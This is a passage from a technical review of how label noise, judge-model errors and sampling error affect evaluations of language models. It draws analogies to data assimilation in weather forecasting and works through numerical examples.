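where π is the share that is truly correct, t is the judge's acceptance rate for correct answers and f its acceptance rate for incorrect ones. If the judge accepts 60 percent of one chatbot's answers and 50 percent of another's, the first is better for any t greater than f. The true shares remain unknown. They are 57 and 43 percent if t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, but 67 and 33 percent if t = 0.7 and f = 0.4.

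With three levels, even the ranking can depend on the judge's unknown errors. Suppose a judge gives two chatbots, M and N, the following scores:

| | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | True mean if the judge is perfect | True mean if the judge gives a third of the true 2s a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot M | 30% | 50% | 20% | 1.90 | 2.15 |
| Chatbot N | 40% | 25% | 35% | 1.95 | 2.08 |

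N is better if the judge is perfect, but M is better if the judge is too strict with middling answers, because M has more of them. The judge's scores are the same in both cases, so collecting more scores wouldn't show which is better. Vossler and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any scale with three or more levels and any number of judges.

This is compatible with the result that three raters can identify a Dawid-Skene model with several classes, which relies on more information and a stronger assumption. Vossler and colleagues use only how often each judge gives each score, without assuming that judges err independently. The Dawid-Skene result requires that assumption and also uses which judges agree on which items. A developer with a five-point scale therefore needs either independent errors or outside knowledge of how the judges err. Vossler and colleagues suggest stating such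 knowledge as a Bayesian prior and checking how much the ranking changes under other priors.

The two-level result assumes that the judge has the same error rates for every chatbot it ranks. Vossler and colleagues relax this assumption for a judge that favours its own answers, provided there are at least two judges and four chatbots. A judge that prefers long answers would still violate the assumption if some chatbots write longer answers than others.

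### Estimating judges and quality together

Two methods from 2026 estimate the reliability of judge models without human labels, and their developers then compare the results with human judgements.

Xu and colleagues fit the model with γ to comparisons of chatbots' answers. In simulations, a standard Bradley-Terry model that treated all judges alike gave intervals that shrank around a biased estimate as data accumulated. The intervals from the model with γ contained the true scores about 95 percent of the time.

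A test on real data used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbots' answers. Ten judge models compared answers by 20 early chatbots, including GPT-4 and the first Claude. The rank correlation with a ranking from human votes was 0.9955 with reliability weights and 0.9699 without them. Both rankings were close to the human one; swapping three pairs of neighbouring chatbots in a list of 20 would give a correlation of about 0.9955. The weights moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but its lead over the runner-up, 0.728 to 0.725, was much smaller than the intervals of about ±0.21.

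Xu and colleagues also combined six weaker judges with two stronger ones, and weighting raised the rank correlation with their reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. That reference came from their own weighted model on the full data, so the result shows that the method can recover its usual ranking from a panel of mostly weaker judges, but not that the ranking is right. They say that γ measures how sharply a judge separates chatbots along the estimated ranking, not whether the judge is objectively correct.

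Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, deals with ratings instead of comparisons. Each item has a hidden quality. Each judge has a sensitivity to that quality and a set of thresholds that allow for how strictly it grades. On a five-point scale, this takes five numbers per judge, while the Dawid-Skene table has 25 cells. Ahn tested a panel of five judge models on human-rated summaries (SummEval), dialogue replies (Topical-Chat) and translations (WMT22). The table gives the rank correlation with the human ratings:

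| Dataset | Number of items | Plain mean | Dawid-Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| SummEval | 50 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
| Topical-Chat | 360 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| Topical-Chat | 50 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
| WMT22 | 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
| WMT22 | 50 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.409 |

AGORA's advantage over Dawid-Skene is clearest with 50 items, which are too few to estimate large error tables well. Weighting also helps more when the judges are uneven. With a more balanced panel of 14 judges, AGORA scored only slightly higher than the plain mean on SummEval (0.577 versus 0.572). When Ahn added up to eight judges that gave random ratings, the plain mean's score fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed above 0.54. Random judges are easy to handle, though, because their errors are independent of everyone else's.

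One judge outside the five-member panel, gemma-4-31B, reached 0.566 on SummEval by itself, more than the panel did with AGORA. A developer would normally need human labels to know which judge to pick, though AGORA's weights give some indication. Across the 14 judges, the rank correlation between a judge's weight and its agreement with humans was between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on the dataset.

Both methods assume that judges err independently once the model accounts for quality and reliability. *CARE* (2026) instead includes hidden factors that several judges may share, such as a preference for length or style, and reports more accurate results than majority vote or averaging. In Ahn's comparison on the full SummEval dataset, CARE scored 0.544, above the plain mean but below AGORA, although Ahn used its default settings.

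### What a correct minority looks like

Suppose two neurologists and eight other raters judge 100 answers to questions about headaches. On 80 answers, each rater errs independently 5 percent of the time. The remaining 20 contain a subtle danger that the neurologists recognise 95 percent of the time and the other eight raters 5 percent. So overall, the neurologists are right on 95 percent of the answers and the other raters on 77 percent.

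A model that assumes independence would estimate roughly the reverse. The eight raters agree with the consensus on 95 percent of the answers and the neurologists on 77 percent, so these become their estimated accuracies. When only the neurologists warn of the danger, each of the eight "safe" votes multiplies the odds in favour of "safe" by 19 (0.95/0.05), and each "not safe" vote divides them by about 3.3 (0.77/0.23). If safe and unsafe answers are equally common, the model puts the odds that the answer is safe at more than a billion to one, whereas a simple vote count would show that two people disagreed.

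The same model can find the experts if the other raters err independently. If each of the other eight is right 60 percent of the time, the two neurologists stand out because they agree with each other unusually often. With the correct accuracies, the neurologists' two votes of "not safe" outweigh eight votes of "safe" by about 14 to 1. But raters who copy each other also agree unusually often, so the labels alone may not be enough to tell whether a small group is expert or shares the same mistakes. Two neurologists who differed from the other raters only in tolerating less risk would also stand out, and the model would record their consistent view as either truth or error.

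A few items with known answers can settle some of these cases. Zhang and Martinez prove that, with true labels for a random subset of items, their model is identifiable even for a judge that is wrong more often than right. In the example with the subtle danger, a random 50 of the 100 answers would include about ten dangerous ones. Later diagnoses would show that each neurologist was right on about 47 or 48 of the 50, and each of the other raters on about 38 or 39. With an answer key written by the other eight raters, the neurologists would instead look less accurate than the others.

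## What can data assimilation contribute?

A weather forecast has to start from an estimate of conditions such as the temperature at every point above the Pacific, because nobody can look up the true values. Forecasters make this estimate through data assimilation, which combines a prediction with measurements and gives more weight to whichever usually has the smaller error. A developer who has a judge model's score for an answer and a few human ratings of it also lacks a true value, and faces a similar problem on a much smaller scale.

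### How a weather centre estimates the atmosphere

Weather forecasters want to know the state of the atmosphere, i.e. the temperature, humidity, wind and so on at every point of a grid that covers the globe. Arcucci, Healy and colleagues (2026), in *The convergence of machine learning and data assimilation in Earth system science*, put the number of variables at about a billion. Observations alone can't determine them all, because many different states would fit the same readings. Forecasters therefore start with a prior estimate, called the background, which is usually a short forecast from the previous estimate. They then correct the background with new observations, and the result is called the analysis.

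Luo (2009), in *Recursive Bayesian Filters for Data Assimilation*, describes a typical six-hour cycle. A physical model runs forward from the last analysis to produce a first guess, which is then corrected using recent observations. The corrected guess is the new analysis, and it is the starting point for the next first guess and for longer forecasts of one to three days.

Many instruments measure the state indirectly. A satellite, for example, records radiation rather than temperature. An observation operator converts a state into the reading an instrument would give in that state, so forecasters can compare the background with what the satellite recorded. Models for human labels also contain observation operators, under other names. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a gap between two hidden scores into the probability of a choice, and a Dawid-Skene error table converts a hidden class into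 the probability of each label.

### Combining a judge model's score with ratings

Suppose the state is the quality of one answer on a scale from 0 to 10, defined as the mean rating that a large population would give it. A judge model predicts 6, with an error variance of 1. Three raters give a mean of 8. If a single rater's error has a variance of 9, the error of their mean has a variance of 3. With B for the variance of the background and R for that of the observation, the update is

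K = B / (B + R) = 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25

analysis = background + K × (observation − background) = 6 + 0.25 × (8 − 6) = 6.5

variance of the analysis = (1 − K) × B = 0.75 × 1 = 0.75

K is the Kalman gain. The analysis stays near the judge model's score because that score has the smaller error variance. If 27 raters had given the same mean of 8, R would be 1/3, K would be 0.75, and the analysis would be 7.5. In both cases the analysis has a smaller variance than either source alone, if the judge model's errors are independent of the raters'.

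An observation operator converts the background into an expected observation, and the gap is the difference between the actual observation and that expected value. If these raters are one point more lenient than the population, the judge model's 6 corresponds to an expected rating of 7. The gap is then 1 instead of 2, and the analysis is 6.25.

Each analysis can serve as the next background. If three more raters also average 8, K is 0.75 / (0.75 + 3) = 0.2. The analysis moves from 6.5 to 6.8 and its variance falls to 0.6, the same result as if all six ratings had arrived together. When the state can change between updates, forecasters add variance for the time that has passed. A developer could do the same for reference labels that age, like the similarity of "Arafat" and "peace" in WordSim-353. Adding 0.25 per year would raise a variance of 0.75 to 1 after one year, so new ratings would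 count for more. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) uses this procedure in language model training to track how difficult each training prompt is for the model. When a prompt isn't used in a training step, its estimated difficulty stays the same and the variance of that estimate grows.

### When a rating samples something else

A perfectly accurate street thermometer can still disagree with the temperature in a forecast model, which is an average over a grid cell several kilometres wide. Forecasters call this mismatch representativeness error. A better thermometer would not remove it, because it comes from the difference between what the instrument samples and what the model variable represents.

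Rating rubrics have the same problem. A developer may want to know how medically sound an answer is, while the rubric's criterion is whether it recommends seeing a doctor the same day. Even if raters applied this criterion perfectly, their labels would still differ from medical soundness, because a sound answer about a mild headache need not recommend a doctor. The same mismatch arises when raters grade one reply but the developer cares about the whole conversation.

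In data assimilation, R includes both kinds of error. If the mismatch has a variance of 1, R rises from 3 to 4 with three raters and from 0.33 to 1.33 with 27. With 27 raters, this cuts K from 0.75 to 0.43 and moves the analysis from 7.5 to about 6.9. However many raters the developer hires, R can't fall below 1 and K can't exceed 0.5. A plain average has no term for the mismatch, so its standard error shrinks towards zero as ratings accumulate. Including the mismatch in R is probably the most useful habit that developers could borrow from forecasters. But a developer can't tell from the ratings how large the mismatch is, and would have to estimate it separately, e.g. by having physicians assess a sample of answers in full.

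Ignoring the mismatch can also lead a developer to blame raters wrongly. *Correcting Observation Model Error in Data Assimilation* (Hamilton, Berry and Sauer, 2018) uses a filter that estimates R from the data while it runs. With a wrong observation operator, the filter's estimate of R grows to include the operator's errors as well as the instrument's noise. A developer who misunderstands what a rubric measures could likewise attribute the resulting discrepancy to noisy raters and hire more of them.

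### Checking the variances without knowing the truth

The update depends on the assumed error variances, 1 and 3, which can't be observed directly. Forecasters check such variances against the gaps between forecasts and observations. If both sources are unbiased and their errors are independent, the gaps average zero and have a variance of B + R, here 4, so a gap of 2 is ordinary. If the gaps over many answers had a variance of 9, at least one of the assumed variances would be too small.

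The variance of the gaps gives only the sum of B and R. B = 1 with R = 3 and B = 3 with R = 1 both give 4, but the analysis of the example would be 6.5 in the first case and 7.5 in the second. If several raters score each answer, their spread gives an estimate of R, which the developer can subtract from the variance of the gaps to estimate B. The estimate of R leaves out any error that the raters share. Similarly, an average gap of one point would show that the judge model or the raters are biased, but not which.

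A third source makes it possible to estimate each error variance separately. Triple collocation, which the Dutch meteorologist Ad Stoffelen introduced in 1998 for winds over the ocean, compares three sets of measurements of the same quantity. Each source may have its own offset and its own scale, as long as it responds to the common quantity in a straight line. If C12 is the covariance between sources 1 and 2, and C11 is the variance of source 1, then

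error variance of source 1 = C11 − C12 × C13 / C23

Independent errors drop out of the covariances, as they do with two raters in classical test theory, so C12, C13 and C23 each equal the variance of the common quantity multiplied by the scales of two sources. In C12 × C13 / C23, the scales of sources 2 and 3 cancel, leaving the part of source 1's variance that comes from the common quantity.

Suppose crowd workers (source 1), physicians (source 2) and a judge model (source 3) score the same answers, with C12 = 4, C13 = 2 and C23 = 2:

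| Source | Variance of its scores | Part due to the common quantity | Error variance | Share due to the common quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 7 | 4 × 2 / 2 = 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Physicians | 5 | 4 × 2 / 2 = 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Judge model | 1.5 | 2 × 2 / 4 = 1 | 0.5 | 67% |

The judge model has the smallest error variance, but only because it uses a narrower range of scores. The physicians rank first in the last column, which adjusts for this. The calculation is factor analysis with one factor and three tests, a method familiar to psychologists, so applying it to human labels requires no new mathematics.

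The method requires independent errors. If the judge model learned from crowd workers' ratings and picked up some of their mistakes, C13 might be 2.8 instead of 2. The formula would then put the crowd workers' error variance at 1.4 and the physicians' at 2.1, which reverses their order. Stoffelen could compare buoys, a satellite radar and a weather model, whose errors are unlikely to be related. Even if the errors are independent, all three sources might respond to kind wording as well as soundness, and the common quantity would then include both.

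### Experiments with a known truth

Researchers can test a data assimilation method directly by simulating the truth. They run a model of the atmosphere, treat the result as real, add noise to produce artificial observations, and check how well the method recovers the state. Hamilton and colleagues tested their method this way on the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system of three variables. They generated 8,000 noisy observations with one observation operator, the function that maps a state to an observation, and gave the filter a very different one.

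After each run of the filter, they measured the difference between the observations and the operator's output, averaged it over similar situations, added it to the operator and ran the filter again. The error in the estimated state, which they could measure only because they knew the true state, levelled off after about a dozen rounds. In a more realistic test, they simulated satellite readings with clouds and gave the filter an operator that did not account for clouds. The correction reduced the error considerably within three rounds.

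AI researchers have used a similar design since at least 2022. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly or trained a model to produce them. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Tracking true quality this way with human raters would have required new labels at every stage. Thomas Coste and colleagues reused the design in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) and added 25 percent label noise to make it less idealised.

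A simulation shows how a method handles the kinds of error the researcher built in. Reversing labels at random produces errors that mostly average out, unlike a danger that every rater overlooks. Meteorologists know a related problem, which is that the task becomes too easy when the same model generates both the truth and the background. Hamilton and colleagues avoided part of this problem by deliberately giving the filter a faulty operator. A comparable test for labels would simulate raters who all miss the same kind of danger and check whether the method still reports high confidence.

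### When the reference is an analysis

Forecasters also have to decide what to compare a forecast with, and the choice can change the result. They can use direct observations, which are noisy and sparse, or an analysis, which covers the whole globe but depends partly on a forecasting model.

AICON is a machine-learning model that the German weather service has used operationally since March 2026. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *AICON*, compared its forecasts for May and June 2026 with those of ICON, the service's physics-based model. AICON's errors in wind, temperature and humidity above the surface were at least 20 percent smaller than ICON's when measured against the service's own analysis. Against weather balloons, the advantage shrank to about 10 percent, and AICON was worse at some heights and in some regions. Near the surface, the choice of reference made little difference.

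Göcke and colleagues attribute the change mainly to interpolation. Balloon readings come at standard pressure levels, while AICON produces forecasts at only 13 heights, far fewer than ICON, so estimating the values in between adds more error to AICON's forecasts. This is a form of representativeness error. Comparing AICON's forecasts with the analysis avoids it because both have the same 13 heights, so the interpolation errors cancel out. They support this explanation by noting that the effect on temperature seems strongest in the upper troposphere, where AICON's heights lie furthest from the balloons' levels. They recommend using the analysis for comparisons of this kind.

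Random error in the reference would shrink the advantage even without interpolation. If one model's true error variance is 1 and another's is 0.64, their typical errors are 1 and 0.8, a difference of 20 percent. Measuring them against a reference whose own independent error has variance 1 raises the measured errors to √2 = 1.41 and √1.64 = 1.28, a difference of 9 percent. For the same reason, two judge models will look more alike when a developer scores them against noisy labels.

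An analysis has a different weakness, which is that it can share errors with the forecasts it is used to score. It uses a forecast from ICON as its background, and AICON learned from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather, that is based on the same forecasting system. Comparing a forecast with the analysis doesn't reveal errors they share. The 20 percent could therefore overstate how well AICON performs, just as the 10 percent could understate it. A developer who scores a judge model against labels that a similar model helped to produce likewise risks overstating the judge's accuracy.

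Changing the reference doesn't always change the results much. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, compared three machine-learning models with the European weather centre's main physics-based model. Their reference was ERA5, a reanalysis that many machine-learning weather models are trained on. They repeated part of the work with the centre's operational analysis, in case ERA5 favoured the machine-learning models, and the results were broadly consistent. But both references come from versions of the same forecasting system, so they may share errors, and Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation ignores errors in either one.

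### Is an analysis a measurement?

In *Reanalyses and Observations*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2016) considers whether a reanalysis can be called a measurement when a forecast helps to produce it. She examines four ways reanalyses might differ from ordinary observations and finds that only one is a serious concern.

Parker argues that inference doesn't distinguish a reanalysis from an instrument reading, because instruments need inference too. For example, wind keeps some rain out of a gauge, so meteorologists correct the reading with an equation for the loss. Reanalyses do differ in relying on forecasts, but she thinks this matters only if the forecasts are inaccurate. They also depend on a prior, because observations alone don't determine the state. But standard records of surface temperature fill the gaps between stations with assumptions about how smoothly temperature varies, and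 scientists still call those records observational.

Parker's concern is that the errors in reanalyses are less well understood than those in conventional measurements. A manufacturer can check a thermometer against a reference standard and state its accuracy, but there is no accurate picture of the whole atmosphere to check a reanalysis against. If there were, there would be little need for the reanalysis. Researchers can hold back some observations as a test, but this either leaves less information for the reanalysis or tests a different version from the one people will use. Many reanalyses also come with no uncertainty estimates. Metrologists regard a measurement as incomplete without one, so Parker concludes that many reanalysis results, taken as measurements, are incomplete. In *Computer Simulation, Measurement, and Data Assimilation* (2017), she describes atmospheric data assimilation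 as a complex measuring practice that is still under development.

Stated uncertainties also let us test whether two sources are consistent. Parker describes a reanalysis of the twentieth century that included error ranges. Its temperatures over land closely followed the thermometer record, which it had not used. The differences were still somewhat larger than the two error ranges allowed, so at least one range was too narrow. Agreement within the ranges would not have proved that either source was right.

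By this standard, combining a judge model with three raters doesn't disqualify the resulting score of 6.5, but the developer would have to report its variance of 0.75 and give good reasons for believing that figure. A majority vote with no stated uncertainty is also incomplete, even though it comes entirely from people.

### Filters for ratings and preferences

Some researchers apply Kalman filters to human judgements. *An offset–drift Kalman filter for continuous emotion recognition and annotation* (2026) is probably the closest to the example with the judge model. Several people rate the emotion in a recording ten times a second, and their mean rating is the reference. A program predicts this mean for the whole recording, and people review only some of the recording's four-second windows. The hidden state is the program's error in each window. The filter estimates this error from earlier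 reviews and adds the estimate to the prediction.

The reviews also have a representativeness problem. Raters take time to react, so the dataset's ratings are shifted back by three seconds. When the program has to predict the next window, ratings exist for only the first second of the four-second window under review, so the filter uses the average error in that second as evidence about all four.

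For preference labels, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) treats the parameters of a reward model as the hidden state. Each new preference updates the estimate of those parameters and its uncertainty. The uncertainty helps to choose the next pair to ask about. A full neural network has too many parameters to track this way, so the method tracks a much smaller set of numbers that captures the network's main directions of change.

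A preference is a yes/no observation, and the Bradley-Terry formula is curved, so they use an extended Kalman filter, which replaces the curve with a straight line at the current estimate. In the simplest case, the state is the gap between two answers' scores, with a background of 0 and a variance of 1. The predicted probability that a rater picks A is 0.5. At this point the curve has a slope of 0.25, and a single vote has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the rater picks A, then

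K = (1 × 0.25) / (0.25² × 1 + 0.25) = 0.8

new gap = 0 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

new variance = (1 − 0.8 × 0.25) × 1 = 0.8

One vote thus raises the predicted probability of choosing A from 50 to 60 percent, and most of the uncertainty remains. Zhou and Biyik report that their method needs fewer preferences and runs faster than other Bayesian approaches. They tested it on simulated control tasks, so its value for language models is still unknown.

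Other work treats a person's goals and beliefs as the hidden state. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) consider a system that estimates this state from a user's words and clicks with a Bayesian filter, and learns rewards from preferences between whole interactions. They prove an upper bound on the error in the learned rewards and split it into parts. One part shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. Another comes from a wrong model of how the hidden state changes, and more comparisons don't remove it.

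Their guarantee applies if the hidden state forgets its past quickly enough:

(1 − κ_P) × (4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

κ_P measures how far the probabilities of the next state overlap, whatever the current state is, and κ_Φ measures the overlap between the observations that different states produce. Both run from 0 to 1. With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, the left side is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, and the guarantee holds. With κ_P = 0.5, it is 1.25, and the guarantee no longer applies, though the filter might still work. A user who keeps one goal throughout a conversation would have a κ_P near zero, so the theory fits such a user poorly. The experiments use synthetic data.

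*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) models how a rater's internal state, such as amusement or frustration, changes as she reads. For a weather centre, the equivalent is the state of the instrument. The rater's next state may depend on everything that has happened so far, not just on her current state. Kausik and colleagues point out that the dynamics of these states can't be learned because nobody observes them, so they work instead with the states' average effect given the visible text.

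These works already propose filtering human ratings and preferences, and the gold reward model is an established form of simulated truth, although it developed separately from weather forecasting. None of them proposes using a judge model's score as the background for a panel's ratings, giving a rubric its own representativeness error, or applying triple collocation to groups of raters. Those three uses are analogies, as is the comparison between AICON's two references and the choice of reference labels.

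### Where the analogy fails

The background in a weather centre comes from physical laws that describe how the atmosphere changes. Preferences have no known laws like these. An answer's text doesn't change between two ratings, and when opinions about it change, no equation predicts the direction. Without dynamics, the Kalman update reduces to a weighted average of a prior estimate and new data, which statisticians can compute without weather forecasting methods. Hamilton and colleagues' method for correcting a wrong observation operator would not transfer, because it gives the filter the equations for the state. With ratings alone, a developer can't tell whether a surprising score reflects the answer's quality or a mistaken assumption about how raters use the scale.

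Rater errors are also correlated, often in ways that are hard to trace. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether labelling conditions change raters' states and systematically distort their labels. If a whole team works late to meet a deadline, averaging its ratings would not remove any bias this caused. Weather instruments can have correlated errors too, but forecasters can compare them with other types of instrument.

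The most serious difficulty arises when a judge model provides the background. A judge model learns from human text and often from human labels, so it may make the same errors as the raters. As an extreme case, suppose the judge model's error has a variance of 1, and the raters' mean contains exactly the same error plus independent noise with a variance of 2. The total variance of the raters' error is 3, as in the original example, so the update would still give a variance of 0.75 for the analysis. The true variance is 1 + 0.25² × 2 = 1.125, which is higher than that of the judge model's score alone.

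The usual check would mislead the developer further. The shared error cancels out of the gap between the judge model and the raters, so the gaps have a variance of 2. The spread among the raters also suggests an R of 2, because an error they all make doesn't cause them to disagree. Subtracting R from the variance of the gaps gives the judge model an error variance of zero, and the developer would conclude that the model is perfect. Comparing its scores with later diagnoses could expose the error, because the result of a scan doesn't depend on how raters or judge models score.

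## How is label noise separated from sampling error?

A benchmark score is an average over many items, and it would change with different items or raters. Suppose a developer randomly samples 500 questions that people have asked a medical chatbot, and raters judge whether each answer is acceptable. They label half of the answers acceptable, so the chatbot scores 50 percent. This score is uncertain partly because of sampling error, since the developer has only 500 of the possible items, and partly because of label noise, since other raters might have labelled the same answers differently. The developer needs to know the size of each part to decide whether to pay for more items or more labels.

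### The variance of an average score

In classical test theory, a label is the item's true score plus an error, e_ij. Here the true score has two parts, μ and a_j:

Y_ij = μ + a_j + e_ij

μ is the score the developer is after, i.e. the average over all possible items and raters, and a_j is the item's difference from that average. If every item gets K labels, all from new raters, the errors are independent. The a_j then average out over N items and the errors over N × K labels, so

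Var(score) = item variance / N + label variance / (N × K)

Suppose the item variance is 0.10 and the label variance is 0.15. They have to add up to 0.25, the variance of any yes/no label that is positive half of the time. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and μ, is the square root of Var(score):

| Labels per item (K) | Var(score) for 500 items | Standard error |
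|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10/500 + 0.15/500 = 0.00050 | 2.2 points |
| 5 | 0.10/500 + 0.15/2,500 = 0.00026 | 1.6 points |
| No limit | 0.10/500 = 0.00020 | 1.4 points |

The standard error can't fall below 1.4 percentage points however many raters the developer hires, because the 500 items remain a sample. Labeling 2,000 items once each would reduce it to 1.1 points and require 500 fewer labels than labeling 500 items five times each.

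The five labels on an answer share the same a_j, so the 2,500 labels in the second row are not independent observations. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of √(0.25/2,500), or 1.0 point, which is too small.

The formula is standard statistics, and Miller (2024) brought it to the evaluation of language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger "super-population". K is the number of times the model answers each question, and the second variance comes from randomness in its answers. As an example, he assumes that the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, which makes the two variances 1/12 and 1/6. Answering each question twice then cuts the total variance by a third and answering four times cuts it by half, but no number of repetitions can cut it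 by more than two-thirds.

### When the same raters label everything

Developers often give all the items to one small team. Suppose the same five raters label all 500 answers, and some of them are more lenient than others. Leniency has a variance of 0.01, which means that raters' acceptance rates typically differ from the average by 10 points. The remaining label variance is 0.14. A rater's leniency is the same on every item, so only the number of raters reduces its effect:

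Var(score) = 0.10/500 + 0.01/5 + 0.14/2,500 = 0.0002 + 0.0020 + 0.00006 = 0.00226

The standard error is 4.7 points, almost three times the 1.6 points for new raters. With 5,000 items it would still be 4.5. A developer who calculates the standard error from the spread between items would get 1.6 points for 500 items and 0.5 for 5,000, because leniency shifts all the items together and so doesn't affect the spread. A 95 percent interval based on these figures would contain μ only about 49 percent of the time with 500 items, and adding items would make it less reliable, with coverage falling to about 17 percent at 5,000.

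Leniency makes up only 4 percent of the total variance in this example. On HealthBench, the physician's identity accounted for a similar 2.4 percent, but HealthBench had 186 physicians to average over. If the developer in the example spread the same 2,500 labels evenly over 100 raters, the leniency term would fall to 0.0001 and the standard error to 1.9 points.

Leniency belongs in the score if the developer wants to know what these five raters in particular think. It cancels out if the same five raters label both chatbots' answers and the developer only wants to know which chatbot is better. But a rater's preference for one chatbot's writing style does not cancel out.

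Questions can depend on each other in the same way. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. A model that misunderstands a passage may get all the questions about it wrong. Accounting for this dependence raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Evaluations that use judge models often have only one "rater". Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, extends the variance formula to include judge models, the wording of their prompts and the interactions between them. One test used three judge models and 141 chatbot answers from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges' average scores accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance of the overall score. Another 16.7 percent came from judges disagreeing about particular answers, and 12.4 percent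 from judges reacting differently to the wording of the prompt. Differences between answers within a hazard category contributed only 20.8 percent. In this test and one on political content, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones.

Three judges are too few to show how much judge models vary in general, though the three judge-related parts made up 68 to 83 percent of the variance whichever judge Messing dropped. He estimates that using three judges and three prompt wordings would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the original cost. Running every combination of five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by a further 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no judge, about 80 percent of the variance came from the questions, so adding questions was the best use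 of money. He treats whether the judges are correct as a separate matter that requires outside evidence.

### Which labels identify which term

A developer can't use these formulas to plan without estimates of the variances, and the design of the labelling determines which of them the data can reveal:

| Design | What the developer can separate | What stays mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| One label per item, each from a new rater | Nothing | Items and all label noise |
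| Several new raters per item | Items from labels | Leniency, firm views on particular items, inconsistency |
| The same raters on every item, once | Items and leniency | Firm views on particular items, inconsistency |
| The same raters on every item, twice | All four | Nothing on this list |

With one label per item, the developer sees only the total variance of 0.25. It could consist of 0.10 item variance and 0.15 label noise. It could also be entirely item variance, if everyone agrees which half of the answers is acceptable, or entirely label noise, if raters label at random with equal odds. The standard error of 2.2 points is correct in all three cases, because with K = 1 it depends only on the total. But the developer can't tell whether more labels per item would help. With five labels per item, the standard error would be 1.6 points in the first case, 2.2 in the second and 1.0 in the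 third.

Adding a second rater resolves this. For yes/no labels, the label variance is half the rate at which two raters disagree. If they disagree on 30 percent of items, the label variance is 0.15 and the item variance is the remaining 0.10. The developer needs second labels on only a random sample of the items. With 200 items, the disagreement rate would have a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, and the estimated label variance would have a standard error of about 0.016.

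If the same raters label every item, the developer can also compare their acceptance rates, which shows that 0.01 of the 0.15 comes from differences in leniency. Having the same raters label the items again splits the other 0.14 into stable disagreement about particular answers and inconsistency. If they change 12 percent of their own labels, inconsistency accounts for 0.06 of the variance and stable disagreement for 0.08. This assumes that raters don't remember their first labels, because a rater who does may repeat a label she would otherwise have changed. The developer should leave some time between the two rounds to make this less likely.

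Larger studies have the same limitation if they collect one score per combination. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary school maths lessons on seven aspects of teaching, using several kinds of prompt. They split the models' errors by transcript, aspect, model and prompt. They point out that the error specific to one combination of all four is mixed with random noise, and that only repeated scores for the same combination would separate the two.

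The distinction matters when a developer wants to excuse a model's errors by arguing that the task is ambiguous. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate ambiguity by having two new people label the items once and comparing their labels with the established ground truth. If the people's error rate is h and the model's is m, they attribute h / (h + m) of the model's errors to the task. When both rates are 20 percent, they attribute half of the model's errors to the task.

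The calculation would give the same result if the annotators had been careless on items that the model labelled correctly. The researchers acknowledge that random human error can distort their estimates, and they tried to reduce it by choosing annotators with relevant expertise and setting no time limit. A second round of labels from the same annotators would have measured how much of the error came from their inconsistency.

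### Noise from questions and noise from answers

A chatbot may answer the same question well on one attempt and badly on the next. The item variance of 0.10 in the medical example therefore comes from both the questions and chance differences in the chatbot's answers. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured both sources on tests with answer keys. Wang calls the variance between questions data noise and the variance between answers to the same question prediction noise, and the two add up to the total variance. Developers can average out prediction noise by running the model repeatedly on the same questions, but they need more questions to reduce data noise.

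Some developers run a benchmark several times and report the spread of the results as their margin of error. Wang notes that this leaves out data noise, since every run uses the same questions. Suppose one model always gets the same 50 of 100 true/false questions right and another always gets the same 52 right. Their scores would never change between runs, but a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because a score of 50 out of 100 has a standard deviation of 5.

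Comparing two models question by question removes much of the data noise, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Wang uses HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, as an example. If the developer compares only total scores, two models that each solve about half the questions need to differ by 11 points before the difference is statistically significant. Either comparing them question by question or averaging over many answers per question lowers this to 8 points. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

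Across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeded data noise in such comparisons. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. The balance depends on the settings, however. On the coding test CRUXEval, prediction noise was larger when the models sampled their answers with a lot of randomness, and data noise was larger when they used little. All of these tests grade answers as right or wrong, and Wang leaves open whether the pattern extends to other kinds of evaluation.

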